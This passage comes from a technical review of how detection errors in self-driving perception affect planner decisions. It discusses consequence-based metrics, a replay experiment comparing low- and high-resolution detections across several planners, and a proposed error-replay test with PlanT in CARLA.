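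Later metrics define the consequences of a perception error differently. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) measures how an error changes the costs a planner assigns to its options. In one of its examples, phantom objects changed those costs considerably but barely changed the plan, so PKL was close to zero. Measuring costs could reveal that a planner was close to switching to another path, but it requires a planner that computes explicit costs.

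Kaul and colleagues' 2026 metrics work without a planner, because they calculate the braking or steering that an error would require. This makes them less precise. On nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars that the braking metric ranked as critical were outside the ego vehicle's path. The calculation ignores lanes, so it includes many cars on the other side of the road.

### Replaying real detection errors as token edits

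Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, came close to running deletion experiments with real detection errors. They ran the same detector on low-resolution and high-resolution images, stored both object lists for each frame, and fed each list to the same planner. The value of the better images is the resulting drop in the planner's loss:

$$V = \mathcal{L}\big(\pi(z_{\text{low}}),\, s\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\pi(z_{\text{high}}),\, s\big)$$

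Here $\pi$ is the planner, $z_{\text{low}}$ and $z_{\text{high}}$ are the two object lists, and $s$ is the reference scene. Switching between the lists is equivalent to a set of realistic token edits, which can add a missed bus, move a car and insert a phantom object at once.

| Planner and recordings | Frames where the loss changed | Share that became worse at high resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Braking rule, all 850 labelled nuScenes scenes | 2,893 of 34,149 | 46.9% |
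| Learned planner used for PKL, nuScenes | 1,612 of 2,655 | 49.3% |
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, nuPlan | 45 of 1,440 | 44.4% |
| IDM, a car-following rule, nuPlan | 5 of 1,440 | 40.0% |

Better images worsened the decision almost as often as they improved it. For the learned planner, "worse" only means further from the recorded path, so the figure is weak evidence about safety. For the braking rule, a smaller test that gave correctly matched objects their true positions linked the rise in losses to false detections. In 76% of the frames that became worse, high resolution had added a false detection that the rule reacted to.

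The consequences also depended on the planner. In 79 frames, switching lists changed the loss of both nuScenes planners, and in 40 of those it lowered one planner's loss and raised the other's. How much an error matters for one planner is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters for another.

In one scene, the high-resolution run detects a bus that the low-resolution run missed. The bus is outside the ego vehicle's path, but its estimated position is inside, so the braking rule brakes hard. Deleting the bus would improve this plan. But CADET's physics score uses the detector's boxes and would probably count the bus as a good reason to brake. Conversely, if the detector places a car three metres to the side when it is actually directly ahead, CADET may flag the planner's reliance on it as spurious. On labelled recordings, auditors could avoid both mistakes by calculating plausibility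 from the labelled boxes.

Cong and Luong also checked whether the effect on a single decision predicts the outcome of a longer drive. They replayed the detections in simulations that branched from the same moment. Of the 70 branches that changed PDM-Closed's safety loss over eight seconds, 57.1% changed it in the same direction as the single-decision result (95% interval 40.5% to 73.2%), so the single decision may have predicted the direction no better than chance. This is the most direct evidence that a one-frame edit can't substitute for a real perception error.

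Replaying stored errors becomes unrealistic when the ego vehicle leaves the recorded path, because the detector would have made different errors from the new position. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) trained a network to generate errors like those a real detector would make in any given scene. Feeding these errors to an imitation-trained planner raised its collision rate by up to 85%. They used the network for stress-testing, so this figure is closer to a worst case than to the effect of ordinary errors.

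The remaining step is to compare replayed errors with runs of the complete system. PlanT would be a good place to start, because its object list holds everything it receives about other vehicles. An experimenter could run PlanT with its detector in CARLA and store the detected and true lists for every frame. PlanT would then drive with the true list limited to the detector's view, and the experimenter would add the recorded misses, the position and speed errors, and the phantoms in turn. Each error should last as long as it did in the original run, and errors that occurred together should stay together.

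With every error in place, PlanT's score should fall to about 57.66, the score of the complete system. If it stayed well above that, the replay would be missing something, such as errors in the predicted route. How much each kind of error lowered the score would depend on the order in which the experimenter added them, so the experimenter would need to test several orders.

Editing UniAD's object queries might not reproduce the complete system's behaviour, even if the edits copied every detection error exactly, because poor images also damage the bird's-eye-view grid, which the planner reads directly. The four-run test could measure how much of a missed car's effect on the plan comes from the grid and how much from the missing object query.
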